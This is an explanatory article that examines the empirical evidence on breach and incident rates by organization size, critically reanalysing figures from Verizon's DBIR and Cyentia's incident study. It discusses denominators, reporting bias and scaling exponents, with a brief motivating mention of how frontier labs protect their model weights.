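# Breach rates and security maturity by organization size: the empirical evidence

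## What it means for a larger organization to be breached more often

Organizations of every size lose data to intruders, dishonest staff and mistakes. Insurers, governments and security companies have collected a good deal of data on whether large organizations suffer such losses more often than small ones. The answer is hard to determine, partly because growth raises the risk in some ways and lowers it in others, and partly because "more often" can mean several things.

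Large organizations have more money for defence. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time people, since a week has 168 hours. A firm of five thousand will hardly notice that cost, but a firm of fifty can't spare the staff. In *The Price of Cyber (In)security*, Biancotti (2018) used Bank of Italy survey data to estimate that Italian firms' median spending on preventing attacks in 2016 was €3,120 among small firms and €44,590 among large ones. That is about fourteen times as much, though a large firm with twenty times the staff would still be spending less per head.

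Large organizations also have more to defend. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, argue that large organizations have assets more worth stealing, more ways in, and more data to be found once someone is inside. Some of the added exposure comes from technology. *Understanding cyber risk drivers and impacts on firms*, which links Bank of Italy survey answers to company accounts for 2014 to 2022, finds that adopting cloud computing and e-commerce platforms was associated with a significantly higher risk of attack. Suppliers are another source. According to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, 45% of large businesses review the security risks of their immediate suppliers, against 11% of micro businesses, "possibly reflecting a more complex supply chain". The higher rate of review can therefore be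 evidence of both better security and greater exposure.

The question matters for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) can run the model. Growth makes the weights easier to steal unless the lab's defences improve faster than its exposure grows, in which case the weights become safer.

### Incidents, breaches and what grows with size

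An incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organization's information or systems. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorized party. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is an incident but usually not a breach, since no data leaves. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* makes the same distinction. Other sources are looser, such as the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which counts businesses that had a "breach or attack". Its percentages are therefore not breach rates in the strict sense.

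Security maturity is the extent to which an organization has working controls, dedicated staff, monitoring and a rehearsed response. The attack surface is the systems, accounts, suppliers and people through which an attacker could get in. Sprawl is growth in the number and variety of systems, sites, suppliers and accounts that must be secured. Optimists about size think that maturity grows faster than the attack surface, while pessimists think that sprawl grows faster than maturity. Both can grow at once in the same company, so settling the dispute requires measuring which grows faster.

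### Four questions that sound like one

Every breach rate has a denominator, the thing by which someone divides the count of breaches. It may be organizations, employees, revenue or insurance policies, and the choice can reverse the answer. Four questions in particular tend to run together:

- Which size group supplies most of the victims?
- How likely is one organization to suffer a breach in a year?
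- How many breaches occur per employee, or per dollar of revenue?
- How bad is a breach when it comes?

A hypothetical economy has 10,000 small firms with 50 employees each and 100 large firms with 5,000 employees each, so each group employs 500,000 people. In one year, 100 small firms and 10 large firms are each breached once.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all victims | 91% | 9% |
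| Chance that one firm suffers a breach | 1% | 10% |
| Breaches per 100,000 employees | 20 | 2 |
| Typical loss per breach | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Typical loss per breach, per employee | $2,000 | $200 |

A newspaper could accurately report from this table that small firms are the main victims, that large firms run ten times the risk, or that large firms are ten times safer for their size. A large firm loses more dollars in a breach than a small firm does, but a smaller share of what it has. The expected yearly loss, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss, is $20 per employee in both groups.

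The most relevant figure depends on who is using it. A government agency deciding where to send free advice will care about each size group's share of all victims. An organization protecting a single valuable secret, such as a set of model weights, needs to know the chance that a single organization is breached and how severe the loss would be, and a low breach rate per employee should not reassure it.

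The chance of a breach also differs from the average number of breaches, because some firms suffer many. Wheatley and colleagues matched their records to American-listed companies and found 735 events at 400 firms between 2006 and 2015, including 17 at HSBC and 8 at Facebook. HSBC therefore averaged nearly two events a year, but the probability of having at least one in a given year cannot exceed one. Among the very largest companies, comparing average counts will therefore show a much wider gap than comparing yearly chances, even with the same data.

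### What counts as size

Size may mean headcount, revenue or market value, and sources use different cutoffs for each. Verizon defines small organizations as those with fewer than 1,000 employees, which includes both a three-person bakery and a factory with 900 workers. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) sorts firms by annual revenue into six tiers, from under $10 million to over $100 billion. A commodity trader with 900 employees and $2 billion in revenue is small by Verizon's definition but falls in the upper half of Cyentia's tiers.

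Measures of size such as revenue and headcount rise together for most firms, so the choice between them may do little harm. It matters for companies with few people and a lot of money, such as frontier labs. It also matters when combining sources, because a finding about firms with over $1 billion in revenue can't simply be added to one about firms with over 1,000 employees.

### The reporting filter

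Nobody has a list of all the breaches that happen. Between a compromise and its appearance in a dataset, somebody must detect it, disclose it and record it. These steps make up the reporting filter, and one can write it as a product:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure and recording

The last term is the chance that a breach enters the dataset once someone has detected it. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a case enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, the case met the report's quality criteria, and it was available to the organizations that contribute data. He warns against reading a figure such as "ransomware was present in 48% of breaches" as a 48% chance of suffering ransomware, because the figure describes only the breaches that met these conditions.

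Unrecorded breaches distort the comparison between sizes unless they make up the same fraction of breaches at every size, and there is little reason to expect that. A firm with a monitoring team will notice intrusions that a firm without one never sees, although a large network also gives an intruder more places to hide. Large organizations' breaches are probably also more likely to be disclosed, since listed companies file reports, attract lawsuits and interest journalists. But some breaches at large organizations are unusually likely to go unrecorded. Verizon notes that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data than publicly disclosed ones.

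The filter can create a size effect out of nothing. Take the invented economy again, and suppose that every firm, small or large, really has a 25% chance of a breach each year. Large firms detect 80% of their breaches, and half of those reach the record. Small firms detect 40%, and a tenth of those reach the record. The recorded rates are then

- large firms: 25% × 0.8 × 0.5 = 10%
- small firms: 25% × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1%

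These rates are the same as those in the table above. An analyst who had only the recorded breaches could not tell whether large firms are ten times as exposed or size makes no difference.

There is some evidence that small events go unrecorded. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, studied 956 recorded losses of personal data, mostly in the United States. Above roughly 70,000 stolen identities, the number of events followed a regular curve, with smaller events more common than larger ones. Below that point, the catalogue held fewer events than the curve predicts. Maillart and Sornette rejected the explanation that attackers prefer big targets and leave small ones alone, citing an estimate that intruders had compromised 100 to 150 million of the world's 600 million computers. Each infected machine could lead to a small theft of identities, yet the catalogue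 contained almost none of these thefts. Their argument concerns home computers, but small firms tend to hold few records, so breaches of small firms would mostly fall in the range where events appear to be missing.

Surveys can capture breaches that firms never made public, but not those that firms failed to notice. The UK government warns that hidden attacks and unidentified breaches may make its own survey's figures too low. If small firms notice a smaller share of their breaches than large firms do, a survey will exaggerate the gap between them.

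### The scaling exponent

A comparison of two size groups depends on where someone draws the line between them. The scaling exponent avoids this by describing how the rate changes along the whole range of sizes. It is the number $b$ in

$$\text{rate} = a \times \text{size}^{\,b}$$

where $a$ is a constant. In the invented economy the large firms have 100 times the employees and 10 times the breach rate. Since $100^{0.5} = 10$, the exponent is 0.5.

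If the exponent $b$ is 0, size makes no difference to the breach rate. If it is 1, the rate grows in proportion to size, so a firm with 100 times the employees has 100 times the breaches. Above 1, the rate grows faster than size. The rate per employee is the breach rate divided by size, so it varies with size to the power $b - 1$. This power is negative when $b$ is between 0 and 1, so larger organizations have more breaches in total but fewer per employee. For example, if $b$ is 0.5 and a firm of 5,000 expects one breach in ten years, a firm of 50 expects one in a hundred years. A hundred firms of 50, with the same total number of employees as the large firm, would therefore expect one breach a year between them.

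Wheatley and colleagues measured such an exponent for 4,950 companies traded on American exchanges, using market value as the measure of size. They compared the size distribution of the breached companies with that of the whole sample. Between about $100 million and $100 billion in market value, breach frequency grew roughly as size to the power 0.6. A company worth ten times as much as another therefore suffered about four times as many breaches, or about 40% as many per dollar of value.

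Wheatley and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the exponent of about 0.6. The first is that a company's exposed surface may grow more slowly than the company, just as a solid's surface grows only as its volume to the power 2/3. The second is that attackers break into divisions rather than whole corporations, as when Sony's PlayStation Network and its film studio suffered separate attacks in 2011 and 2014. Earlier research had found that a firm's largest division also grows as firm size to the power 2/3. Both explanations are suggestive at best, because a near match between two exponents is weak evidence of a cause and the researchers had too little data to separate the effect of size from that of industry.

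The reporting filter also affects the exponent. If the chance that a breach is recorded grows as some power of size, that power adds to the true exponent. In the invented economy with equal true rates, the filter accounted for the whole 0.5. To account for the whole 0.6 here, the chance of a breach being recorded would have to be about 63 times higher at the top of a thousandfold range of market value than at the bottom. Even if every breach at the largest companies became public, fewer than 2% of those at the smallest would have. That gap seems unlikely among companies that are all listed on American exchanges, so the filter probably inflates a real effect. This argument is much weaker for unlisted firms, where disclosure is patchier.

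The same formula can describe severity, with the size of the loss in place of the rate, but the results may depend heavily on how organization size is measured. Maillart and Sornette used the number of employees at 269 universities and 105 listed companies, and found that the largest losses per event (the 99th percentile) grew as headcount to the power 1.3. Organizations with ten times as many employees lost about twenty times as many identities in the worst cases. Wheatley and colleagues used market value and the 90th percentile, and found an exponent of 0.66, with growth levelling off above a market value of $10 billion. Maillart and Sornette were two of the three researchers on that study as well, so the gap probably reflects the different size measures, percentiles and mixes of organizations more than a disagreement over method.

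The number of records a company loses per year is its number of breaches times the average number of records lost in each, so the exponents that relate these two factors to company size add. If the size of ordinary breaches grew with company size as that of large breaches does, the records lost per year would grow as market value to the power of about 1.26, at least for companies worth less than $10 billion. Larger companies would then have fewer breaches per dollar of market value but lose more records per dollar.

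## Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report: many small victims, but no rate

Verizon's latest annual report covers 22,625 breaches. Among those where Verizon knows the victim's size, 94% hit organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. That figure alone doesn't show that small organizations run a greater risk, because nearly all organizations are small. Verizon counts only organizations that have had an incident, but government counts of firms and workers can supply a rough denominator for a breach rate. A harder problem is that Verizon doesn't know the victim's size in two-thirds of the breaches, and the remaining third look unusual.

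### How Verizon collects its cases

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, gathers cases that somebody has already investigated, insured or made public, rather than surveying a sample of organizations. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports almost a hundred contributors, including incident response companies, small forensics firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. Verizon also draws on law firms, industry groups that share security information and its own investigators. The cases in the 2026 edition date from November 1, 2024 to October 31, 2025.

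Contributors keep their records in different ways, so Verizon converts them all into a common coding scheme called VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing). A VERIS record states who acted, what they did, which asset they affected, and whether that asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. To pass Verizon's quality test, a case must have at least one known type of action, such as hacking or malware, and at least seven coded details across 34 fields. Verizon exempts denial-of-service attacks that flood a target with traffic from the seven-detail rule, and makes exceptions for confirmed breaches. A case can pass even if nobody recorded how many employees the victim had.

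When a case is missing a detail, Verizon leaves it out of any percentage that depends on that detail. This doesn't bias the percentage if details are missing at random, but if they are missing more often in certain kinds of case, the percentage underrepresents those cases.

The mix of contributors also changes from year to year. For the 2026 edition, Verizon added contributors and collected more cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns, espionage campaigns and ransomware groups, who typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The total number of cases reached a record, but a good part of the rise may come from wider collection. New contributors can also change the figures for earlier years. The 2026 edition gives different median ransom payments for 2023 and 2024 than the previous edition did, because companies that negotiate and trace payments have since joined. A change in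 the split between small and large victims from one edition to the next could also come from changes in who contributes and how cases are collected.

### The counts by size

Verizon breaks down its cases by the victim's number of employees:

| | Small (up to 1,000) | Large (over 1,000) | Size unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 7,257 | 528 | 24,076 | 31,861 |
| Breaches | 7,153 | 466 | 15,006 | 22,625 |
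| Breaches as a share of incidents | 99% | 88% | 62% | 71% |

The 94% comes from dividing 7,153 by the 7,619 breaches in which the organization's size is known. Of all breaches, 32% were at organizations known to be small, 2% were at organizations known to be large, and the remaining 66% could belong to either group.

Overall, there are about 15 small victims for each large one, but the ratio varies widely by industry. It is about 3 to 1 in the information sector, with 202 small victims and 59 large ones, and about 66 to 1 in construction. Presumably some of this difference reflects how many large firms each industry has, which is another reason not to treat the counts as measures of risk.

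### Dividing by firms and by employees

One can estimate the relative rate from the counts and the number of firms in each group:

$$\frac{\text{breaches per large firm}}{\text{breaches per small firm}} = \frac{466}{7{,}153} \times \frac{\text{number of small firms}}{\text{number of large firms}}$$

Using the number of employees instead of the number of firms gives a comparison per employee. The Census Bureau's *2022 SUSB Annual Data Tables by Establishment Industry* (2025), from its Statistics of U.S. Businesses, give both numbers for the United States by enterprise size. Many summaries of American business data divide firms at 500 or 10,000 employees instead of Verizon's 1,000. These summaries still set limits on the figures for Verizon's size groups, since every firm with over 1,000 employees also has over 500.

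The number of firms is easier to find. Apollo's *2.3 million firms in the US with more than 5 employees* (2024), an investment company's chart of Census data, shows 19,688 firms with 500 or more employees in 2021. Morris County EDC's *Recognizing Big Drivers of U.S. Economy*, also using Census data, counts 5.38 million smaller employers that year. Firms with 500 or more employees were therefore about 0.36% of all employers, and firms with over 1,000 were an even smaller share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found a similar share, 0.4%, for firms with 500 or more employees in March 2005, so the proportion seems fairly stable.

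The limits are wider for the share of private-sector workers at firms with over 1,000 employees. Certified EO's *How many businesses are there in America* reports that roughly 30% of private-sector workers are at the 1,112 firms with over 10,000 employees, so the share is at least that high. The SBE Council, an advocacy group for small business, cites a government estimate that small businesses employ 46.8% of private-sector workers. The government usually defines a small business as one with fewer than 500 employees, which leaves 53.2% of workers at firms with 500 or more, so the share at firms with over 1,000 is at most 53.2%.

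If large firms made up 0.36% of all firms, the most they could, each would have about 18 times as many recorded breaches as a small firm. If their share is smaller, the gap is wider. Per employee, however, small firms have more recorded breaches than large firms, from 7 times as many if large firms account for 30% of jobs to 17 times as many if they account for 53%.

For example, suppose large firms make up 0.2% of all firms and employ 45% of workers. These are round numbers within the limits, not official figures.

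- Per firm: 466/7,153 × 99.8/0.2 ≈ 33, so a large firm has about 33 times as many breaches.
- Per employee: 466/7,153 × 55/45 ≈ 0.08, so large firms have about 13 times fewer.

With these shares, the average large firm has about 400 times as many employees as the average small one. A 33-fold increase over a 400-fold range of size implies a scaling exponent of about 0.58, close to the 0.6 that Wheatley and colleagues found among listed companies. But the match means little, because the first exponent is based on headcount and uses denominators from another source, while theirs is based on market value.

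The calculation also applies American shares to breaches worldwide. Only 8,426 of Verizon's 22,625 breaches (37%) are listed under North America, and other countries may have more or fewer large firms. Verizon's victims also include schools and government agencies, while the Census tables cover businesses.

We also can't use these counts to estimate a given firm's chance of being breached. If just 1% of America's 5.38 million smaller employers were breached in a year, there would be about 54,000 breaches, more than twice the number Verizon collected from the whole world. Uneven reporting can also distort the comparison between large and small firms. If breaches at large firms were 33 times as likely to reach one of Verizon's contributors as breaches at small firms, that would account for the whole difference per firm in the worked case.

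### Whether the breaches of known size are typical

Verizon's profile of small victims is oddly uniform. It attributes 100% of their breaches to outsiders and 100% to financial motives. In the full dataset, insiders were involved in 12% of breaches, mostly through mistakes, and some of the outsiders were spies. At that rate, about 860 of the 7,153 breaches at small organizations would have involved an insider, but a figure that rounds to 100% outsiders allows for at most about 35.

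Errors are the main pattern in 8% of breaches overall, but three other patterns, all involving deliberate attacks, account for 100% of breaches at small organizations. Personal data was exposed in 23% of all breaches, yet it is no longer on the list of data commonly taken from small victims. It is hard to believe that small organizations almost never have breaches caused by errors, because the most common error in Verizon's data is sending information to the wrong recipient, which can happen at any organization that uses email.

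The most likely explanation for the gaps is that contributors record the victim's size mainly in certain kinds of case, especially ransomware and similar extortion. Verizon does not give a reason, so this is an inference, but the types of data breached are consistent with it. Verizon's coders often choose the category "internal" data for ransomware cases, where nobody is sure what the attackers took. That category appears in 97% of breaches at small organizations, compared with 67% of all breaches. Ransomware groups also publicize their victims, so anyone can look up roughly how many employees each victim has.

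The industry figures can also be used to check this. If size is known mainly in extortion cases, industries breached mostly by outside criminals should have fewer victims of unknown size.

| Industry | Breaches with known size | Involving outsiders | Financially motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Administrative services | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| Construction | 64% | 99% | 97% |
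| Manufacturing | 45% | 95% | 87% |
| Education | 19% | 78% | 78% |
| Utilities | 11% | 97% | 36% |
| Public administration | 7% | 56% | 69% |

The pattern broadly holds, with exceptions. In company management, a small category, outsiders committed all the breaches for financial gain, but Verizon knows the victim's size in only 30% of them. The sources of cases also differ by industry. Verizon receives government incidents from relatively few contributors, and government bodies often have to report more kinds of incident than private firms do, so public administration would look different in any case.

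The gaps in the data matter more for some comparisons than for others. The next table still assumes that large organizations make up 0.2% of firms and employ 45% of workers, but varies the proportion of the 15,006 breaches at organizations of unknown size that happened at large ones.

| Share of unknown-size breaches at large organizations | Breaches per large firm, relative to a small firm | Breaches per employee at small firms, relative to large ones |
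|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times | 39 times |
| 6%, as among breaches of known size | 33 times | 13 times |
| 23%, as among those of known size in the information sector | about 100 times | 4 times |
| 65% | about 410 times | equal |

Large firms have more recorded breaches per firm in every row. Even if every victim of unknown size were small and large firms made up the full 0.36% of firms, a large firm would still have nearly six times as many recorded breaches as a small one. The missing sizes therefore can't reverse that result, although unequal reporting could. The comparison per employee is much more sensitive to the missing sizes. A moderately higher share of large victims among the unknown cases would shrink the gap from 13 times to 4. The gap would close only if about two-thirds of the unknown cases were at large organizations, which seems unlikely, but Verizon's data can't rule it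 out.

### Ransomware and small organizations

Verizon describes small organizations as disproportionately affected by ransomware. They made up about 96% of victims in ransomware cases where Verizon knows the victim's size, compared with 94% for breaches of every kind. That is 24 small victims for each large one in ransomware cases, and 15 across all breaches. If both figures come from the same set of records, ransomware featured about 1.6 times as often in breaches at small organizations as in breaches at large ones. Because the 96% is rounded, the true factor could be from 1.4 to 1.8.

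A breach at a small organization is more likely to involve ransomware than a breach at a large one, but that doesn't show that small organizations are more likely to suffer ransomware. At least 99.6% of American firms fall below Verizon's size cutoff, so if ransomware struck firms without regard to size, small firms should make up at least 99.6% of victims. They make up only 96%, which means that large firms have at least about 11 times as many recorded ransomware cases per firm as small ones.

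This doesn't fit well with one reading of Verizon's explanation, which is that ransomware groups attack any organization whose passwords have been stolen or whose devices are unpatched, whatever its revenue. Attackers who ignore size could still hit large firms more often, because a large firm has more passwords to steal and more devices to leave unpatched. Attackers may also prefer victims who can pay more, or Verizon's contributors may be more likely to see attacks on large firms. We can't tell from the counts which of these explanations is right.

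Verizon also warns that ransomware groups reuse old breaches, repost those of other criminals and invent some to build a reputation. If the sizes of small victims come largely from the groups' own announcements, some of the 7,153 breaches may be duplicates or made up, and Verizon does not estimate how many.

### Verizon's own warnings

In its appendix on method, Verizon calls its data a "sample of convenience", meaning it used the cases available instead of drawing cases at random. It doesn't claim that its findings represent all breaches at all organizations, and it acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are so plentiful. It also describes its work as exploration, which can find correlations but can't establish causes.

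Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for figures based on all its breaches. This margin covers only random sampling error and assumes that Verizon drew its cases at random from all the world's breaches. It doesn't account for breaches that never reach a contributor or victims whose size nobody recorded, so the 94% figure could still be far from the true proportion.

Martin-Vegue warns that ransomware's 48% share of breaches is not a firm's chance of suffering a ransomware breach. To estimate that chance for a given year, one would have to multiply the 48% by the firm's yearly chance of any breach. The result would be 2.4% for a firm with a 5% chance of a breach and 0.24% for a firm with a 0.5% chance. Verizon's 48% is compatible with both results, so it can't show which is closer to the risk at a reader's own firm.

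Martin-Vegue also points out that every organization in the dataset had defences that failed. He does not conclude that they all had poor security, since some had decent defences and bad luck, and others had strong defences but faced determined attackers. The data leave out the organizations that fought off their attackers. If large firms stop a greater proportion of attacks than small ones do, Verizon's counts do not show it, and nobody can use those counts to work out how much the large firms' security spending achieved.

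He advises organizations to use the figures for their industry, size and region as a baseline, then adjust it using evidence about themselves. He gives most weight to past incidents, tests by hired attackers, the controls that failed in other organizations' breaches, and the ability to detect intrusions. He gives less weight to compliance records, conversations with peers and insurers' questionnaires. In his example, an imaginary hospital has suffered two successful phishing attacks in eighteen months, and 28% of its staff click on simulated phishing messages. It requires two-factor authentication for email but not for remote access to its network. The hospital concludes that it is more vulnerable than its baseline, extends the requirement to remote access and trains its staff continuously. Six months later, the click rate is down to 8%.

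This is sensible guidance on which weaknesses to fix. The hospital knows that its staff click on fewer bad links, but it cannot learn from Verizon how many hospitals of its size had no breach that year.

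## Cyentia's incident study: rates by company revenue

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, compares recorded incidents with the number of companies of each size. Verizon can't do this because it has no count of the organizations that escaped a breach. In Cyentia's 2025 study, companies with more than $100 billion in annual revenue had about 1,170 times as many recorded incidents per firm as companies with less than $10 million. The study also estimates a company's chance of having at least one incident in a year, which is only about 5.8 times as high for the largest firms as for the smallest. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from which firms Cyentia includes in the denominator.

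### The database and the model

Cyentia gets its incident data from Zywave (formerly Advisen), a company that gathers loss data mainly for insurers. Zywave's database holds over 150,000 incidents from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Cyentia analyzed incidents from 2008 to 2024, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsored the study. Cyentia counts outages and lost equipment as well as stolen data, so its figures are incident rates, not breach rates.

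The Cyentia Institute estimates a firm's yearly chance of an incident by sliding a 12-month window along the record, one month at a time, and counting each firm's incidents in every window. In the study's 2022 edition, this gave up to 107 observations per firm from ten years of data. The overlapping windows smooth the estimates, but they add less information than the same number of independent observations would, because neighbouring windows share eleven months and a single incident can appear in twelve windows.

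Cyentia then fits a random-effects model to these counts. Such a model gives each group of firms its own rate but treats the groups' rates as draws from a common distribution. A group with little data therefore gets an estimate closer to the overall average than its own data alone would give. Few companies have revenue above $100 billion, so the model may understate how far they differ from the rest, though Cyentia describes the model too briefly to show by how much.

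Cyentia models the probability of each possible number of incidents in a year and reports the chance of at least one. For a typical firm, that chance rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024.

### Two measures of the gap

Cyentia reports results for six revenue tiers. It calculates the multiples in the table below by comparing the number of incidents in each tier with the number of firms in that tier, using firm counts from Dun & Bradstreet, a business data company. The last column comes from the probability model.

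| Annual revenue | Multiple around 2009 | Multiple in 2024 | Chance of an incident, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 | 2.49 |
| More than $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | 3.46 |

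Dividing the bottom row by the top row gives the two gaps, 620/0.53 ≈ 1,170 and 3.46/0.60 ≈ 5.8. Both measures rise with each step up in revenue, but the chance of an incident rises only slightly until revenue passes $1 billion.

Cyentia describes the benchmark in the last column as the median across all organizations. The two middle tiers, at 0.80 and 1.20, average exactly 1, so the benchmark is probably the midpoint of the six tiers. A typical organization would be much smaller than one at that midpoint. The choice of benchmark doesn't affect the ratio between any two tiers.

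### What "620 times" means

Cyentia describes its figure of 620 in different ways. In its key findings, it contrasts the largest corporations with smaller businesses and calls the corporations' rate 620 times higher. Beside the chart, it writes that the top tier had 620 times more incidents than there are companies in it, and that only a fraction (0.53) of the smallest firms are affected. The web page for the study, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study 2025* (2025), gives a rate "620× higher" after adjusting for the number of organizations, but gives no comparison group.

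The wording beside the chart can't be literally true, because it would mean that each of the largest companies had 620 incidents in a year. Cyentia counted about 3,000 incidents a quarter in 2024, or 12,000 a year, so just 20 such companies would account for all of them, leaving none for smaller businesses, which by Cyentia's count have the largest share. The figure for small firms is also too high to be literal. If there were only a million firms with revenue under $10 million, 0.53 incidents each would come to 530,000 a year, far more than Cyentia's total.

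The comparison with smaller businesses also fails. The largest firms' multiple is 1,170 times that of firms with revenue under $10 million and about 295 times that of firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million.

The figure of 620 is probably better read as the top revenue tier's share of incidents divided by its share of firms, which would mean that a company in that tier has 620 times the incident rate of the average firm. The Cyentia Institute made this kind of calculation in its 2020 edition for the Fortune 1000, a magazine's list of the thousand largest American companies by revenue. These companies made up less than 0.08% of American firms but had 20% of the recorded incidents, so Cyentia divided 20 by 0.08 and reported 250 times more events than expected from the number of companies. Cyentia doesn't explain the multiples for revenue tiers, but in its charts by industry it explains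 that a multiple above 1 means a high incident frequency for the number of firms.

These multiples don't give absolute rates. If the average firm had a recorded incident once every 1,000 years, a company in the top tier would average 0.62 incidents a year, and one in the bottom tier would average one about every 1,900 years. If the average were once every 100 years, both rates would be ten times higher, but the gap between them would still be 1,170-fold.

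### Why the two gaps differ

Cyentia doesn't know how many organizations exist, so its probability model divides by the number that have ever had a recorded incident. Cyentia calls the result an upper bound and argues that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one before. Restricting the count this way removes most small firms from the denominator but hardly any large ones.

Cyentia's 2022 edition shows how much the choice of denominator matters, because it gives the chance of at least one incident under two of them. The upper bound uses only organizations in the database, and the lower bound uses all American firms registered with Dun & Bradstreet. The last column is the lower bound divided by the upper bound, a rough estimate of the share of firms in each tier that had ever had a recorded incident.

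| Annual revenue | Upper bound | Lower bound | Implied share of firms in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | 11.53% | 0.46% | 4% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 12.95% | 2.18% | 17% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 17.04% | 6.56% | 38% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 21.93% | 14.20% | 65% |
| More than $100 billion | 29.33% | 29.30% | about 100% |

The estimated rate for the largest firms is about 2.5 times that for the smallest group shown under the upper bound and 64 times under the lower one. The ratio changes because the estimate for the smallest group varies 25-fold, while the estimate for the largest firms is 29% under both bounds. Wheatley and colleagues found a similar imbalance among companies listed on American exchanges, where nine of the ten largest had suffered a recorded breach, compared with 400 of all 4,950.

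In 2022, Cyentia said the true rate was somewhere between the two bounds and that the upper bound was probably too high, because some registered firms may hardly use computers and so face little risk. By 2025 it reported only the upper bound, as the more cautious figure for risk managers. But overstating small firms' risk while leaving the estimate for large firms almost unchanged makes size look less important than it is.

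Repeat incidents also make the two measures differ, because they raise the multiple but not the chance of at least one incident. The average number of incidents equals the chance of at least one, plus the chance of at least two, and so on. Cyentia's lower-bound figures for one, two and three incidents add up to 0.42 a year for the largest firms and 0.0048 for firms with $10 million to $100 million in revenue. That raises the ratio from 64 to about 88, and counting years with four or more incidents would raise it further.

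In the multiples, the gap between the same two tiers is 295-fold. Some of the remaining difference between the multiples and the 2022 table may come from the dates, since the multiples cover a single year and the table covers 2012 to 2021. Including firms under $10 million, which the table omits, widens the gap to 1,170-fold.

The most relevant denominator for a company's chance of an incident in a given year is all firms at real risk, including those never hit. The lower bound uses a denominator closer to this than the 2025 model does, at least for businesses that depend on computers, but it still misses incidents that never became public.

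### Estimating the scaling exponent

Between any two tiers, the scaling exponent is

$$b = \frac{\ln(\text{rate ratio})}{\ln(\text{revenue ratio})}$$

Cyentia doesn't give typical revenues for its tiers, so they have to be assumed. With $5 million for the smallest firms and $200 billion for the largest, revenue differs by a factor of 40,000. The results are

- from the multiples: ln 1,170 / ln 40,000 ≈ 0.67
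- from the modeled probabilities: ln 5.8 / ln 40,000 ≈ 0.17

At an exponent of 0.67, the largest firms have about 34 times fewer recorded incidents per dollar of revenue than the smallest.

Assuming different revenues changes these estimates only moderately. If typical small-firm revenue is $1 million, the exponent from the multiples falls to 0.58 and the one from the probabilities to 0.14. They can't exceed 0.77 and 0.19 respectively, because every company in the top tier takes in at least 10,000 times as much as any in the bottom tier. If the recorded rates are right, both exponents are therefore below 1 whatever the typical revenues are.

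The lower bound from 2022 gives an exponent of about 0.5, assuming typical revenues of $50 million and $200 billion. This is probably the best of the three estimates for the yearly chance of an incident, because its denominator includes firms that were never hit.

A single exponent also hides differences between tiers. If typical revenue rises tenfold from one tier to the next, the multiples give exponents of 0.60, 0.54, 0.65, 0.38 and 0.91 for the five steps. The last may be too low, because companies between $10 billion and $100 billion probably cluster near the bottom of that range. If their typical revenue is $25 billion, revenue rises only eightfold at the last step. The multiple for that step is also about eight, so the exponent would be about 1.

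The estimate of 0.67 is close to the 0.6 that Wheatley and colleagues found using market value. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both rely on incidents that became public and the same reporting bias could inflate both.

### What the 2020 edition found

In 2020, Cyentia reported a much steeper rise. In its chart, the yearly chance of a recorded incident was 0.06% for firms with $1 million to $10 million in revenue and 89% for those above $100 billion, about 1,500 times as high. The accompanying text has lower figures for the larger firms, including just over 75% for the top tier. The trade publication Claims Journal repeated the lower figures.

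Cyentia concluded that incidents become roughly ten times as frequent with each tenfold increase in revenue, which would be an exponent of 1, but its chart doesn't support this. Over five tenfold increases in revenue, the chance of an incident rose by a factor of 1,500 instead of 100,000, for an exponent of about 0.63. That exponent is lower partly because a chance can't exceed 100%, however many incidents a firm has. The same edition gives the largest firms a two-in-five chance of ten or more incidents in a year, and its other figures for repeat incidents imply an average of at least 5.5. Using average counts instead of chances raises the exponent to about 0.77 or more, but an exponent of 1 would require about 80 recorded incidents a year at each of the largest firms.

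The 2022 estimate of 29% for the top tier is about a third of the 89% in the 2020 chart, although the two editions cover most of the same decade. The change presumably comes from revisions to the data and the model. With so few companies in the tier, a change this large is a reason not to rely on any single edition's figure.

The most reliable comparison in the 2020 edition is within the Fortune 1000, because Cyentia had a complete list of the companies and their incidents are more likely to become public. The yearly chance of an incident was 45.5% for the top 250 companies and 10.5% for the bottom 250. If typical revenue in the top group is ten to twenty times that in the bottom group, the exponent is roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Unequal reporting is still a concern here, but less so than in a comparison between very large and very small companies.

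### Subsidiaries and visibility

Cyentia suspects that its data lists some subsidiaries' incidents under the parent company. It offers this as an explanation for the high rate among holding companies, but the same practice would affect any comparison by revenue. Suppose a group with $200 billion in revenue owns 40 subsidiaries with $5 billion each, and each subsidiary has one incident every four years. If the database lists all of these incidents under the parent, the group has ten a year, which is 40 times as many as an independent $5 billion company with identical security. Its revenue is also 40 times as large, so incidents rise in proportion to revenue (an exponent of 1). This may partly explain why the multiples rise so steeply among the largest companies.

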